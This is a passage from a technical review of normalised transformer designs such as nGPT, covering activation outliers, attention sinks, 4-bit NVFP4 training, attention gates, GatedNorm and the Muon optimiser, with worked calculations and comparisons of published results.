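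*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) reports the most recent and largest comparison, using a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active per token. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token, and it replaces many attention layers with a recurrent design called Mamba-2. The normalised version needed about half as many tokens as the standard one. After 1 trillion tokens, its validation loss was 1.175, compared with 1.211 for the standard version.

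| Study | Parameters | Baseline | Tokens the baseline needs, relative to nGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nGPT* | 0.5 and 1 billion | without QK-norm | 4 to 20 times |
| Franke and colleagues | 0.5 billion | without QK-norm | 1.8 times |
| Franke and colleagues | 0.5 billion | with QK-norm | 1.29 times |
| Loshchilov and Ginsburg | 30 billion | same hybrid without normalisation | about 2 times |

The factor of 2 includes the effect of more than normalisation, because Loshchilov and Ginsburg also changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the way gradients pass through the logit scale. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, one of these changes, a softer version of Adam's $\epsilon$, saved 15% to 20% of the tokens by itself. They also brought back some warm-up. Over the first 10% of training, they gradually raise the learning rates of the logit scales and most Mamba parameters, and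 the cap on how far a weight vector may turn in one step.

### Unit length does not prevent concentration

Suppose the stream has a width of 4,096 and one coordinate equals 0.9 on every token. That coordinate holds 81% of the squared length, and the other 4,095 share the remaining 19%. Because the squared entries of each token sum to 1, kurtosis reduces to $d\sum_j s_j^4$, where $s_j$ is the root mean square of channel $j$. If the other channels are equal in size,

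$$\text{Kurt}=4{,}096\left(0.9^4+4{,}095\Big(\frac{0.19}{4{,}095}\Big)^2\right)\approx2{,}687$$

The highest possible value at this width is 4,096. Less extreme coordinates also produce clear outlier features:

| Largest coordinate, on every token | Share of squared length | Kurtosis | Max-median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 (all equal) | 0.02% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.4 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 34 | 20 |
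| 0.9 | 81% | 2,687 | 132 |

The row for 0.3 closely matches the earlier example of a channel at 20 among entries of 1. Normalisation has changed only the units.

Some common tests for outliers are useless on an nGPT stream. Its activations can't reach the usual cut-off of 100 for massive activations. Kurtosis would miss a spike on the first token, as it would in a post-norm model with gains of 1, but the max-median ratio of individual tokens would still detect it.

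The update rule allows such concentration to develop in at least two ways. One is that several branches write to the same channel. If each step size is 0.25 and each branch's output lies entirely in that channel, five branches raise the channel's value from 0.016 to 0.91.

The other way an outlier feature could arise is through the step sizes, without any branch writing a large value. Suppose one channel has a step size of zero in every branch, while the others have 0.25 and receive updates unrelated to their current values. Interpolating between unrelated vectors gives a shorter vector, but the frozen channel keeps its value, so its share grows each time Norm restores the length. That share rises from 0.016 to 0.9 in 24 branches, half the number in a 24-layer model, and levels off near 0.93. This would happen on every token. The published averages of the step sizes don't show whether trained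 models have such channels. Using a single step size per branch would prevent this growth, and in a 0.5-billion-parameter model it raised the validation loss by only 0.22%.

A large coordinate could also be useful to a model. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers rescale a token's other channels through normalisation. This still works in nGPT, because raising one coordinate to 0.9 shrinks the rest of the vector to 44% of its former length.

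It is less clear how nGPT affects attention sinks. As with an output norm, an attention branch in nGPT cannot add a near-zero update. It leaves the stream unchanged only if it returns $h$, which it could do by having each token attend to itself. This might make sinks less useful, but individual heads may still use one, and the learned scales allow logits large enough for it. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, $s_{qk}$ averaged 1.51 with heads of width 64. If all its entries had that value, the largest possible logit would be about 18.

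Whether trained nGPT models have outliers therefore has to be measured. A brief literature search found no paper that reports kurtosis, spike sizes or sink ratios for nGPT, although such measurements may exist. The NVIDIA team examined the weights and found that nGPT's input embeddings spread more evenly over different directions than those of a standard model, and that its attention matrices were further from losing rank. These findings are weak evidence either way, because both properties stay the same under any rotation of the stream, whereas an outlier feature depends on how the stream lines up with individual channels.

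### Why nGPT tolerates 4-bit arithmetic

The closest published evidence comes from quantisation. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) compares nGPT with a standard transformer in NVFP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits and gives every block of 16 numbers its own scale. Standard transformers usually need extra steps to train in NVFP4, such as applying a random Hadamard transform, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours, and computing a fresh scale for each whole tensor at every step. The researchers left out both steps for nGPT and kept only stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that errors average out.

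To find out why this works, they trained both designs with 12 layers, a width of 4,096 and 3.6 billion parameters. They then measured the signal-to-noise ratio of a tensor $T$ and its quantised copy $\hat T$:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|T\|^2}{\|T-\hat T\|^2}$$

They report it in decibels, $10\log_{10}\text{SNR}$, so 10 decibels more means ten times less noise energy for the same signal. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a dot product, a sum of 4,096 products of a weight and an activation. This is the ratio at each stage of that calculation, averaged over the layers:

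| Quantity | GPT | nGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights | about 19 dB | about 19 dB |
| Individual activations | about 19 dB | about 19 dB |
| Products of the two | about 16.5 dB | about 16.5 dB |
| Complete dot products | 18.6 dB | 26 dB |

The quantisation error is about 11% of the size of the original values (19 decibels) in both GPT and nGPT, so normalisation doesn't make the individual numbers easier to quantise. nGPT's whole advantage appears when the products are added, where the error is about 12% in GPT but only 5% in nGPT. The gap is similar in every layer.

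The difference comes from correlation between the terms. Let $D$ be the number of terms, $\sigma_s^2$ the variance of each true product and $\rho$ the average correlation between two of them. The variance of their sum is

$$\text{Var}(S)\approx D\,\sigma_s^2\big(1+(D-1)\rho\big)$$

Rounding errors are almost uncorrelated in both models, so the variance of their sum is only $D\sigma_n^2$, where $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of a single error. If the sums have negligible means, summing the terms multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by about $1+(D-1)\rho$.

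The measured correlation was 0.000093 in GPT and 0.00132 in nGPT. Both are tiny, but they add up because 4,096 terms form more than 8 million pairs. The formula gives a factor of 1.4 (1.4 decibels) for GPT and 6.4 (8.1 decibels) for nGPT. The measured gains were 2.2 and 9.4 decibels, each about one decibel higher, so correlation accounts for most of the difference between the two models.

The researchers could not say where the correlation comes from and left this for future work. The correlation also appeared in a one-layer network, which suggests it isn't an accident of one training run. They predict the advantage will grow with width, and their formula gives a ninefold difference at a width of 16,384. This prediction assumes that wider models have the same correlations. They checked that the correlation stays constant over shorter sums, but those sums came from the same models of width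 4,096.

The lower error in each layer should make the whole network less sensitive to small disturbances. Adding random noise to all weights at once raised GPT's loss 3.5 times as fast as nGPT's. nGPT's best learning rate was also the same in 16 bits and in NVFP4, whereas GPT's differed by a factor of 16.

### Training results in NVFP4

The main test used dense models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. The GPT run in NVFP4 kept the Hadamard transforms and tensor scales, but the nGPT run did not. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

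| Model | Loss | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 16-bit | 1.47 | 45.23 | 33.66 |
| nGPT, 16-bit | 1.46 | 45.50 | 36.24 |
| GPT, NVFP4 | 1.52 | 42.56 | 29.49 |
| nGPT, NVFP4 | 1.50 | 43.57 | 35.56 |

NVFP4 lowered GPT's score on the mathematics problems by 4.2 points and nGPT's by only 0.7. On MMLU the losses were closer, at 2.7 points for GPT and 1.9 for nGPT. The 4-bit nGPT model was better than the 4-bit GPT model. The paper claims that nGPT won on every task, but the two 4-bit models tied at 58.64 on WinoGrande, a commonsense test.

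The larger test used a hybrid mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. After roughly 500 billion of a planned trillion training tokens, the loss of the 4-bit nGPT model was almost identical to that of its 16-bit version. Both designs kept the last 15% of their layers in higher precision than 4-bit.

The 16-bit versions of GPT and nGPT also reached similar losses in this test. This suggests that normalisation alone does not halve the tokens needed for training, and that much of the reduction in *Training nGPT* came from its new training recipe. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in schedule and training length.

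The researchers acknowledge that they analysed the signal only in models of width 4,096, and that 500 billion tokens is a short training run compared with the 20 trillion or more that leading models now use. The 1.2-billion-parameter models also kept their embeddings, nonlinear operations and batched matrix products in 16 bits. Batched products normally include the attention dot products, so the results provide little evidence about attention in 4 bits.

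### Robustness is not evidence that outliers are gone

These results do not show that nGPT has no outliers. The paper argues that a normalised model cannot rely on a few large coordinates to produce a large dot product, but unit length does not prevent this. If a hidden state and a weight vector both have 0.9 in the same coordinate, that coordinate alone contributes 0.81 to a dot product that cannot exceed 1.

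The equal figures of 19 decibels for individual activations are also inconclusive, because this measure detects outliers poorly. In NVFP4, an entry rounds to zero if it is less than about 1/24 of the largest entry in its block. In the vector with one coordinate at 0.9, the others are 132 times smaller, so the 15 that share its block round to zero. The 4,080 in other blocks keep their usual precision. The large coordinate also counts towards the signal, so if the format stores it almost exactly, the whole vector reaches about 25 decibels, higher than the 19 of a vector without outliers. A model with severe outliers could therefore score the same as one without them, or higher.

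Two findings do count against severe outliers. The first is that nGPT trained well without Hadamard transforms, although its extra 7 decibels of margin in the dot products could also have absorbed some damage from outliers. The second is that the squared mean of a dot product was far below $D$ times the variance of one term. A channel fixed at 0.9 would normally exceed this limit, because with weights of typical size its constant contribution would be about four times as large. A channel fixed at 0.3 would contribute only a tenth of the limit and could go unnoticed, despite a kurtosis of 34.

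This may not matter to someone who only wants to train or run a model in NVFP4, since the dot products are accurate either way, but it matters for other formats. With one int8 scale per tensor, a coordinate of 0.9 would set the grid spacing to 0.0071, about the size of a typical entry elsewhere in the vector, so most other entries would round to −1, 0 or 1 grid steps.

### Magnitude in the learned scales

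Large numbers are still necessary in some parts of a network whose vectors all have length 1, and nGPT puts them in its learned scales. The clearest case is the logit scale $s_z$, which averaged about 61 in a 0.5-billion-parameter model after 52 billion tokens. Loshchilov and Ginsburg tracked its mean in a dense 8-billion-parameter model over 4 trillion tokens. After a brief initial phase, the mean grew in proportion to the logarithm of training time and had not levelled off by the end.

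A standard transformer can do the same thing out of sight. The lengths of the rows in its output matrix act as logit scales, so nGPT may only have made visible a growth that also happens elsewhere. The growth affects training because the gradient passes back through the same multiplication:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial c}=s_z\odot\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z}$$

where $c$ stands for the logits before scaling and $z$ for the logits after it. As $s_z$ grows, so does the gradient that reaches every earlier layer, whatever the learning-rate schedule. Loshchilov and Ginsburg therefore divide $s_z$ by its mean in the backward pass only. The logits themselves stay as large as before.

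The growth in $s_z$ moves magnitude out of the residual stream, but it isn't an outlier feature, because $s_z$ has one entry per vocabulary item rather than per channel and the reported growth is in its mean. An outlier is more likely to arise from the scales inside the feed-forward branch, where each intermediate channel has its own entries in $s_u$ and $s_\nu$, and a large entry amplifies that channel on every token.

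The size of these scales depends on arbitrary training choices. In the standard setting, the means of the two feed-forward scales ended at 1.24 and 1.12. When the NVIDIA team made the scales learn 32 times as fast, the means ended at 2.75 and 11.2, but the validation loss changed by only 0.05%. For large positive inputs to SiLU, the second setting makes the intermediate activations about 22 times as large. Two nGPT models with nearly the same loss can therefore have very different activations inside their branches.

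Fixing the scales avoids this uncertainty. With $s_{qk}$, $s_u$ and $s_\nu$ all held at 1, validation loss rose by only 0.20%. In their hybrid models, Loshchilov and Ginsburg also scaled the inputs to the Mamba and mixture-of-experts blocks by a single number instead of a vector, so the scale could not favour one channel over another, and they saw no significant difference.

### Two inputs that nGPT leaves unnormalised

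According to *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit*, the official nGPT code doesn't normalise the inputs to the attention output matrix or the second feed-forward matrix. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists the input to the second feed-forward matrix as one of the two places where activation outliers occur in standard transformers, and traces the outliers there to large weights in the two matrices before it.

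In nGPT the weight vectors have a fixed length, but they can still align with the hidden state. With a width of 4,096 and scales of 1, a hidden state that points in the same direction as both weight vectors of an intermediate channel gives $u=1$ and $\nu=64$, so their gated product is 64. For ordinary values of $u=1/64$ and $\nu=1$, the product is about 0.011. A spike can therefore be more than 5,000 times the usual size, much like the one that SwiGLU produces in pre-norm models. As with any output norm, normalising the block's output would keep the spike's size from reaching the residual stream.

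The input to the attention output matrix has less risk of outliers because it is a weighted average of value vectors whose entries are cosines, so none of its entries can exceed 1 in magnitude.

The 4-bit models normalise both inputs, so their results apply to a modified nGPT and may not carry over to the official code. In exact arithmetic the modification need not change the model, because dividing the whole input vector by its length only rescales the branch output, and the next Norm removes this rescaling. The division helps the quantiser by setting a known limit on the size of each entry. It keeps the proportions within the vector the same, so an outlier there would remain.

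### Approximate normalisation in anGPT

Computing a length for every token takes time. Franke and colleagues replace most of these calculations with constants in a variant called anGPT. Their idea is that long random vectors of the same kind have nearly the same length, so one fixed factor can serve for all of them. If $h$ and the branch output are unrelated unit vectors and $\alpha$ is the step size, the expected squared length after interpolation is

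$$(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2=1-2\alpha+2\alpha^2$$

Multiplying by the inverse square root of this expression brings the typical length back to 1. The paper gives the expression itself as the factor, apparently by mistake. Measured in tokens, the paper's anGPT model trained 1.4 times as fast as a transformer with QK-norm, though each step took about 3% longer.

The approximation uses the same factor for every token, so a token whose branch outputs keep aligning with its current direction can become longer than the others. With a step size of 0.2 in every channel, its length could approach 8. A spike on such a token could then exceed 1, which is impossible in nGPT's stream.

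Franke and colleagues' method may have an advantage over nGPT in how it limits the weights. At the end of a branch, nGPT normalises the vector that each intermediate channel writes to the stream, but these vectors could all have a large entry in the same stream channel. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with 4,096 intermediate channels and a stream width of 1,024, the weights that write to one stream channel normally have a combined length of about 2. If every vector had 0.9 in that channel, the combined length would be 58. Franke and colleagues instead limit the weights that feed each output channel to a combined length of 1, so no stream channel can receive larger values merely because its weights are larger.

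The length of the input vector to each layer grew sharply with depth in the standard model, stayed constant in nGPT and grew only slightly in anGPT. The distribution of that input over channels was not measured, so these results don't show whether anGPT has fewer outliers.

### Constraining only the weights

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, report an outlier measure, but for a design that shares only some features with nGPT. They fix the Frobenius norm of each hidden weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) but leave the hidden states free to vary. The blocks are pre-norm, with QK-norm and a learned gate on the attention output.

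For each token, researchers measured the share of entries in each branch's output that lay more than five standard deviations from the token's mean. In mixture-of-experts models with 8 to 20 layers and up to 13.3 billion parameters, this share fell as the models grew. They conclude that larger models trained in this way don't develop more activation outliers.

The measure supports a weaker conclusion, because it covers only what each branch adds and not the residual stream, where additions can accumulate. It also counts an outlier at 6 standard deviations the same as one at 40. The deeper models are also wider, going from 1,024 channels to 2,560, so the share of outliers would fall from 0.098% to 0.039% even if every token still had exactly one. There was no matching count for models with unconstrained weights, so the effect of the constraint is unknown.

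Another of their experiments shows that fixed weight norms alone don't keep activations steady. They trained dense 20-layer models with the same constraint, with and without the attention gate. The size of the feed-forward output jumped at around 110 billion tokens in both models without the gate, one of which had QK-norm. It stayed smooth in the model with both the gate and QK-norm.

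## Gates, attention biases and optimisers as companion changes

Most changes to the norm layers shrink spikes but leave attention sinks in place. The sink ratio in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models stayed between 42% and 61% under every arrangement of norm layers they tried, and QK-norm hardly changed first-token attention in Tao and colleagues' comparison. Because sinks persist across so many designs, they probably do something useful. They may let an attention head contribute nothing, or outliers of all kinds may help normalisation rescale the rest of a vector. If either explanation is right, a model with another way to do the same job should produce fewer outliers. Gates and learned biases are meant to reduce outliers in this way.

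### Heads with nothing to add

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read needs a harmless token to attend to. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) added gates to BERT and image models to help such heads "do nothing", and found less extreme attention and smaller outliers.

A little algebra shows how a sink does this. Let $p$ be the attention weight on the sink, $v_s$ the sink's value vector and $\bar o$ the output the head would have if the sink were absent. Then

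$$o=p\,v_s+(1-p)\,\bar o\approx(1-p)\,\bar o$$

because sinks usually have short value vectors. If $s$ is the sink's logit and $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated logits of all other tokens,

$$1-p=\frac{Z}{e^{s}+Z}=\sigma(\ln Z-s),\qquad\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The sink therefore multiplies the head's output by a sigmoid, the same function used in explicit gates. This gate is nearly closed when no token matches the query, because $Z$ is small, and it opens when a good match raises $Z$.

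Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that, apart from the sink, sink heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and suggest that the sink lets these heads ignore distant text. Training on texts of at most 256 tokens left the sink ratio at 42.1%, close to the baseline's 46.0%. Computing the loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 cut the ratio to 1.2%. However, measurements on 64-token texts could have missed sinks at later positions.

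### Outliers as scaling factors

Qiu, Huang and colleagues extend the argument from softmax to RMSNorm, which shrinks a token's other channels when one of them is large. Suppose one channel of $h$ has magnitude $r\|h\|$, and its gain is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain. They derive the limit

$$\text{rms}\big(\text{RMSNorm}(h)\big)\le\max_j|\gamma_j|\,\sqrt{1-r^2+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

With $r=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.004$, the outlier limits the normalised vector to 44% of the size it could otherwise have. A model could therefore use the outlier's size to control how strongly a token's other features enter the next branch.

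The small $\epsilon$ comes from their measurements of a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters. Channel 304 was large on nearly every token, and its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains were near 1. The channel affects the scale of the vector, but its gain then shrinks the channel itself almost to zero. This resembles an attention sink, which receives most of the attention but has a short value vector.

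### Removing outliers without a substitute

The inequality shows that outliers can rescale a vector, but not that models need them to. To test this, Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained pre-norm models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and suppressed the outliers in several ways. They repeated most of the tests with a gate on the attention output, which gives each head another way to contribute nothing. The losses are final training losses:

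| Change | Largest activation, no gate | Loss, no gate | Largest activation, with gate | Loss, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Clip the stream at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Clip the stream at 10 | diverged | diverged | 10 | 1.960 |
| Sigmoid instead of SiLU in the feed-forward branch | 1,300 | 1.975 | 800 | 1.955 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 | 32 | 2.041 |

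Without the gate, every change that reduced outliers also raised the loss, and clipping at 100 made training diverge too. With the gate, clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, and the bounded sigmoid did slightly better than SiLU. Differences of a few thousandths between single runs could be noise, but the change from divergence to a normal loss is too large for that. It is good evidence that the gate replaces some function of the outliers. However, clipping doesn't isolate the effect of removing outliers, because a hard clip normally also blocks the gradient through every clipped entry.

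The DynamicTanh result is harder to interpret. DynamicTanh raised the loss by 0.252, which means about 29% higher perplexity, but it matched RMSNorm in experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. The learning rate may explain the conflict. Without a gate, DynamicTanh trained successfully only at 0.0005, about a ninth of the baseline's rate, and the comparison has no RMSNorm model at that lower rate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for both designs. Qiu, Huang and colleagues describe a search over learning rates but not over the initial $\alpha$, which Zhu and colleagues had to tune for each width. The experiment by Qiu, Huang and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence that rescaling permits high learning rates than that good performance depends on rescaling.

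### Gates on the attention output

The most thorough study of such gates is by Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Their gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the token doing the attending:

$$o_i'=\sigma(W_g\tilde h_i)\odot o_i$$

Here $\tilde h_i$ is the normalised input of the attention branch for token $i$, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The gate can have one value per channel of each head or one value per head. The per-head version adds 1.6 million parameters to a model with 15 billion.

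Each variant of this mixture-of-experts model was trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation figure below is the average of each layer's largest value, so it isn't comparable with the largest value anywhere in the residual stream.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation, layer average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
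| Per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Per channel, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Constant for all inputs | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Per channel, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row best supports the idea that sinks let heads do nothing. Its gate responds to the input just as the successful per-channel gate does, but the sink remains almost as strong as in the baseline because the gate can at most halve a head's output and cannot shut it off.

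The gate also has to be able to close for one query while staying open for others. A gate on the value vectors can't do this because it depends on the token being attended to, so it scales that token's value vector by the same amount for every later query. Such a gate removed most of the massive activations but left 29.7% of the attention on the first token, another case of attention sinks without large activation spikes.

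Gating may lower perplexity by making heads more expressive, so the improvement doesn't show that sinks were harming the baseline. Qiu, Wang and colleagues point out that a head's value and output matrices act as a single low-rank linear map, and that a nonlinearity between them adds expressiveness. Normalising each head's output without a gate lowered perplexity to 5.847, achieving most of the best gate's improvement.

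The gate also makes training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate to 0.008 raised the baseline's perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20. At the higher rate, sandwich norm brought it back to 7.41 and the gate to 7.33. The gate had a much larger advantage when the context window was extended. Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained models to read 32,000 tokens and then stretched the position encoding to 128,000. Before the extension, the gated model scored 79.8 on a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens and the baseline scored 79.5. After it, they scored 58.8 and 31.7 at 128,000 tokens. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that an attention sink cannot adapt to a changed position encoding without enough retraining.

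### Gates that depend on the hidden state

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested gates in their own 7-billion-parameter baseline, varying both what the gate depends on and how many values it has:

| Gate depends on | Values | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate (baseline) | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state | one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
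| Current hidden state | one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing | one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing | one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing | a single value | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Gates that use the current hidden state almost eliminate sinks if each head has its own gate. When all heads share one gate value per token, the model can't turn off one head while keeping another active, and most of the sinks remain. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate that responds to context. Their results agree well with those of Qiu, Wang and colleagues, although the two groups used different architectures, data and measures.

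Constant gates, which don't depend on the input, are a useful control. Multiplying a head's output by a constant is a linear operation that the output matrix could already perform, so the gate gives the trained model no new ability. Qiu, Wang and colleagues are therefore probably wrong to attribute the benefit of their constant gate to nonlinearity. Yet constant gates roughly halved the largest activation in both studies. This reduction must come from a change in how the weights train, so it is weak evidence for any theory of what large activations do.

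Sun, Canziani and colleagues say the best gates effectively eliminate spikes, but the largest values with those gates, 186 and 202, are still above the usual cut-off of 100. The largest value in their OLMo-style model was 92, with a sink ratio of 42.0%. A gate is the better choice for removing sinks, but the OLMo-style combination of norm layers gave smaller spikes.

### Sink logits and attention biases

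A model can also keep the softmax and give it somewhere other than a real token to send spare attention. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, does this with a learned sink logit. In a typical version, each head $h$ has one extra number $b_h$ in the denominator:

$$A_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(z_{i,j})}{\exp(b_h)+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(z_{i,m})}$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. The head's output equals ordinary softmax attention multiplied by $\sigma(\ln Z_i-b_h)$, where $Z_i$ is the sum of exponentiated logits over real tokens. This factor depends on the text through $Z_i$ even though $b_h$ is constant, which explains how a fixed sink logit can replace sinks when a fixed gate cannot.

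For example, if $b_h=7$ and there are 100 tokens at a logit of 0, the head passes on 8% of its output. If one of those tokens has a logit of 10 instead, it passes on 95%. But with 4,096 irrelevant tokens at a logit of 0, it passes on 79%, because many small terms add up. To keep its output small in long texts, the head has to learn lower logits for irrelevant tokens, a problem that an explicit gate doesn't have.

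A more flexible option adds a learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ to each head, as if there were one more token. This extra token's logit, $q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_h}$, varies with the query, and setting $v'$ to zero makes the token contribute nothing to the head's output. The design addresses the link between spikes and sinks, because the model has a learned constant key and no longer needs a spike to produce one. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that attention sinks on real tokens disappear in several designs that add a learned bias to the softmax, including one that Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024.

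Sink logits and attention biases move the outlier into a parameter, where it serves as the sink for the model's spare attention. This helps low-precision arithmetic, because a few extra numbers per head are easier to handle than an activation in the thousands.

None of this removes outlier features, which both GPT-OSS and the gated Qwen3-Next still have. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that outlier features also remained in a model with linear attention, which has no softmax and so no need for a sink, even though massive activations disappeared and the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 510. This fits their view that softmax encourages sinks and massive activations, while RMSNorm encourages outlier features.

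### Gates and scales around norm layers

If outlier features serve to rescale a vector in RMSNorm, the substitute belongs at the norm layer. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tried two. The first, PreAffine, multiplies the channels by a learned vector $\lambda$ before normalisation:

$$\text{PreAffine}(x)=\text{RMSNorm}(\lambda\odot x)$$

A channel of ordinary size can then become large just before the root mean square is computed, and rescale the others as before. The other substitute, GatedNorm, puts a small gate after the norm layer:

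$$y=\text{RMSNorm}(x),\qquad y'=\sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)\odot y$$

The two matrices pass through a bottleneck of about 16 channels. They add 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model, about 0.2% (the paper gives 2%, which appears to be a mistake), and increase its running time by about 5%.

| Norm layer, all with an attention gate | Largest activation | Loss |
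|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| GatedNorm, sigmoid in the feed-forward branch | 280 | 1.948 |

PreAffine moves the outlier into a parameter. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, one entry of $\lambda$ grew to 7.19, while the gain applied after normalisation in the same channel fell to 0.06. With GatedNorm, the gains stayed much closer to 1 (the most extreme was 0.73), so apparently no channel needed much suppression after normalisation.

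A GatedNorm variant with one gate value per token reduced outlier features about as much as the full version but hardly improved the loss. Rescaling the whole vector is evidently enough to replace the outliers, and the improvement in loss comes from controlling channels separately. The gate also recovered much of the performance lost with DynamicTanh. With gates on both the attention output and the DynamicTanh layers, the loss fell to 1.969, only 0.018 above that of the comparable RMSNorm model.

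The 4-bit results show why it matters whether an outlier has been removed or only moved. Scores are averages over eleven tests for the 24.6-billion-parameter model after 500 billion training tokens. All versions have an attention gate, and the 4-bit versions use SmoothQuant, which shifts large scales from activations into weights.

| Norm layer | 16-bit | 4-bit | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
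| RMSNorm | 52.71 | 51.23 | 1.48 |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 50.23 | 2.76 |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.56 | 1.23 |

PreAffine halved the largest activation in this model, from 1,960 to 988, but lost nearly twice as many points as plain RMSNorm when going from 16 to 4 bits. Judging by the residual stream alone, one would expect it to lose fewer. GatedNorm lost the least, but only a quarter of a point less than RMSNorm. Most of its lead over RMSNorm in 4 bits was already present in 16 bits, and a single mathematics test accounts for about 0.8 points of that 2.1-point lead.

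### Changing the optimiser instead

All the models in the gating studies above were trained with Adam or AdamW. But in He and colleagues' pre-norm models, running AdamW in rotated coordinates was enough to remove most of the degradation from int8 quantisation, so the case against pre-norm depends partly on the optimiser.

Muon avoids per-coordinate scaling in another way. It takes the running average $M$ of a weight matrix's gradient, writes it as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$ (the singular value decomposition) and replaces all the singular values in $\Sigma$ with 1:

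$$\Delta W=-\eta\,UV^\top$$

Muon approximates the update $-\eta\,UV^\top$, where $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $M$. Rotating the coordinates by $R$ turns $M$ into $RM$ and the update into $-\eta\,RUV^\top$, which is the same update in the new coordinates. Unlike Adam's update, it therefore doesn't favour any particular channel.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combine Muon with two architectural changes. One is a single-scale RMSNorm, which has one learned gain for the whole vector:

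$$y_j=\gamma\,\frac{x_j}{\text{rms}(x)}$$

With a single $\gamma$, the norm layer cannot amplify one channel more than another. The other change is a learned projection after the embedding, which redistributes large values from the embedding table.

"Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models" describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens with 2% training overhead. Its activations had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in a standard model. A normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0, so the activations were spread almost like one. After aggressive 4-bit quantisation, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Some of that difference may have existed before quantisation.

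Park and colleagues say each part addresses a different source of outliers: Muon removes the optimiser's bias towards particular channels, the single gain prevents amplification in the norm layers, and the projection addresses outliers from the embeddings. The overall comparison changes all three together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The single gain would probably not be enough alone, since He and colleagues' pre-norm models developed strong outlier features under AdamW even without any gains.

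Park and colleagues conclude that outliers are a consequence of training strategy and not inherent to language models. Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that outliers serve a necessary function. Both could be right, because RMSNorm scales a vector by its total length, regardless of how that length is spread across the channels. Suppose 81% of a token's squared length lies along one fixed direction that runs through all 4,096 channels in random proportions. RMSNorm shrinks the rest of the vector just as much as if a single channel held that 81%, but no channel stands out and excess kurtosis is close to zero. A model trained with Muon could therefore still rescale its features through one dominant direction that would not be detectable from kurtosis or the largest activation.

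## How to check whether an outlier was removed or moved

A design can remove outliers from the residual stream but still have them in a gain, a key, a weight or a hidden layer, as happened with PreAffine's learned vector and the OP block's QK-norm gains. A check therefore has to cover the whole network and compare it with a baseline trained the same way. Each of the five steps below relies on the ones before it.

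### 1. Match the runs

The new design and the baseline need the same data, optimiser settings and number of training tokens. They should also reach about the same loss because, as He and colleagues point out, it isn't fair to compare outliers between architectures that learn at different speeds. If one model learns faster, it helps to compare them at equal tokens and again at equal loss. A real reduction in outliers should appear in both comparisons.

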